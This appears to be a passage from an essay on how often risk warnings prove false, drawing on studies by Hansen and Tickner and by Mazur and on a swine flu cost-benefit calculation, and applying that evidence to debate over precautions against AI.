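Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers labelled many uncertain risks as real, sometimes by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but are still confident that genuine false positives are rare.

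Their standard of proof makes false positives hard to identify. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If evidence of safety is that scarce, many false alarms will stay in the "jury is still out" category indefinitely. Of the 64 cases they classed as real, unresolved or false, 6 percent would be false positives if every unresolved risk proved real, and 56 percent would be if none did.

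The definition also excludes alarms that most people would call false. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case doesn't count because regulators never restricted the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but such exclusions remove some of the best examples for someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong.

### How many warnings are wrong?

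Even a perfect sorting of the 88 cases would not show how often warnings are false. The sample consists of alleged false alarms, so 4 in 88 is the share of those allegations that held up. It leaves out warnings that nobody disputed and false alarms that were forgotten before a critic wrote about them. Suppose regulators had acted on 200 warnings. If the four false positives were the only ones, 2 percent of those warnings were false. If critics had noticed only one false positive in ten, there were 40, or 20 percent.

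Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but they had no comparable count of false negatives. The agency's case studies are mostly false negatives because its editors looked for them.

Allan Mazur studied warnings instead, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his book of the same name. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had listed in the 1970s, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 percent) mistaken. If the 31 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mistaken share would be about 26 to 59 percent.

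This sample is much better for the purpose, though it leaves out warnings that never became controversial. How a warning is classified still depends on who classifies it. In the cranberry scare of 1959, Americans feared that a weedkiller on the fruit caused cancer. Mazur counts the scare as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as unresolved.

Mazur also found that warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of hype made no difference. If the pattern holds outside health and the environment, exaggerated news coverage of a danger from AI would be no reason to dismiss the danger.

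### Coffee, swine flu and AI

People who dismiss warnings about AI tend to cite single false alarms. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to a viral argument that fears about AI are wrong because people once wrongly feared coffee. He points out that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, so a sceptic who cites coffee would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He admits that people on his own side make the same mistake when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

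Alexander suspects that nobody has made such a count and that it may be impossible. Mazur's 31 cases cover part of the count, but they include only dangers that somebody warned about. They omit dangers that nobody mentioned until the damage was done, for much the same reason that Maas's list omits abandoned ideas.

A false alarm can also be a sensible decision. The swine flu campaign cost roughly $225 million, including the lawsuits that followed, and doctors reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, before officials stopped it. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost $7 billion and about 70,000 American lives. If vaccination could have prevented another like it, the campaign was worth the money at any probability above about 3 percent:

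break-even probability = cost of precaution / harm prevented = 0.225 / 7 = 3.2 percent

Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI can therefore accept that most warnings are false and still favour precautions. But slowing AI could have far greater downsides than a vaccination campaign, because it would also delay AI's benefits. It would prevent harm only if the extra time made AI safer.
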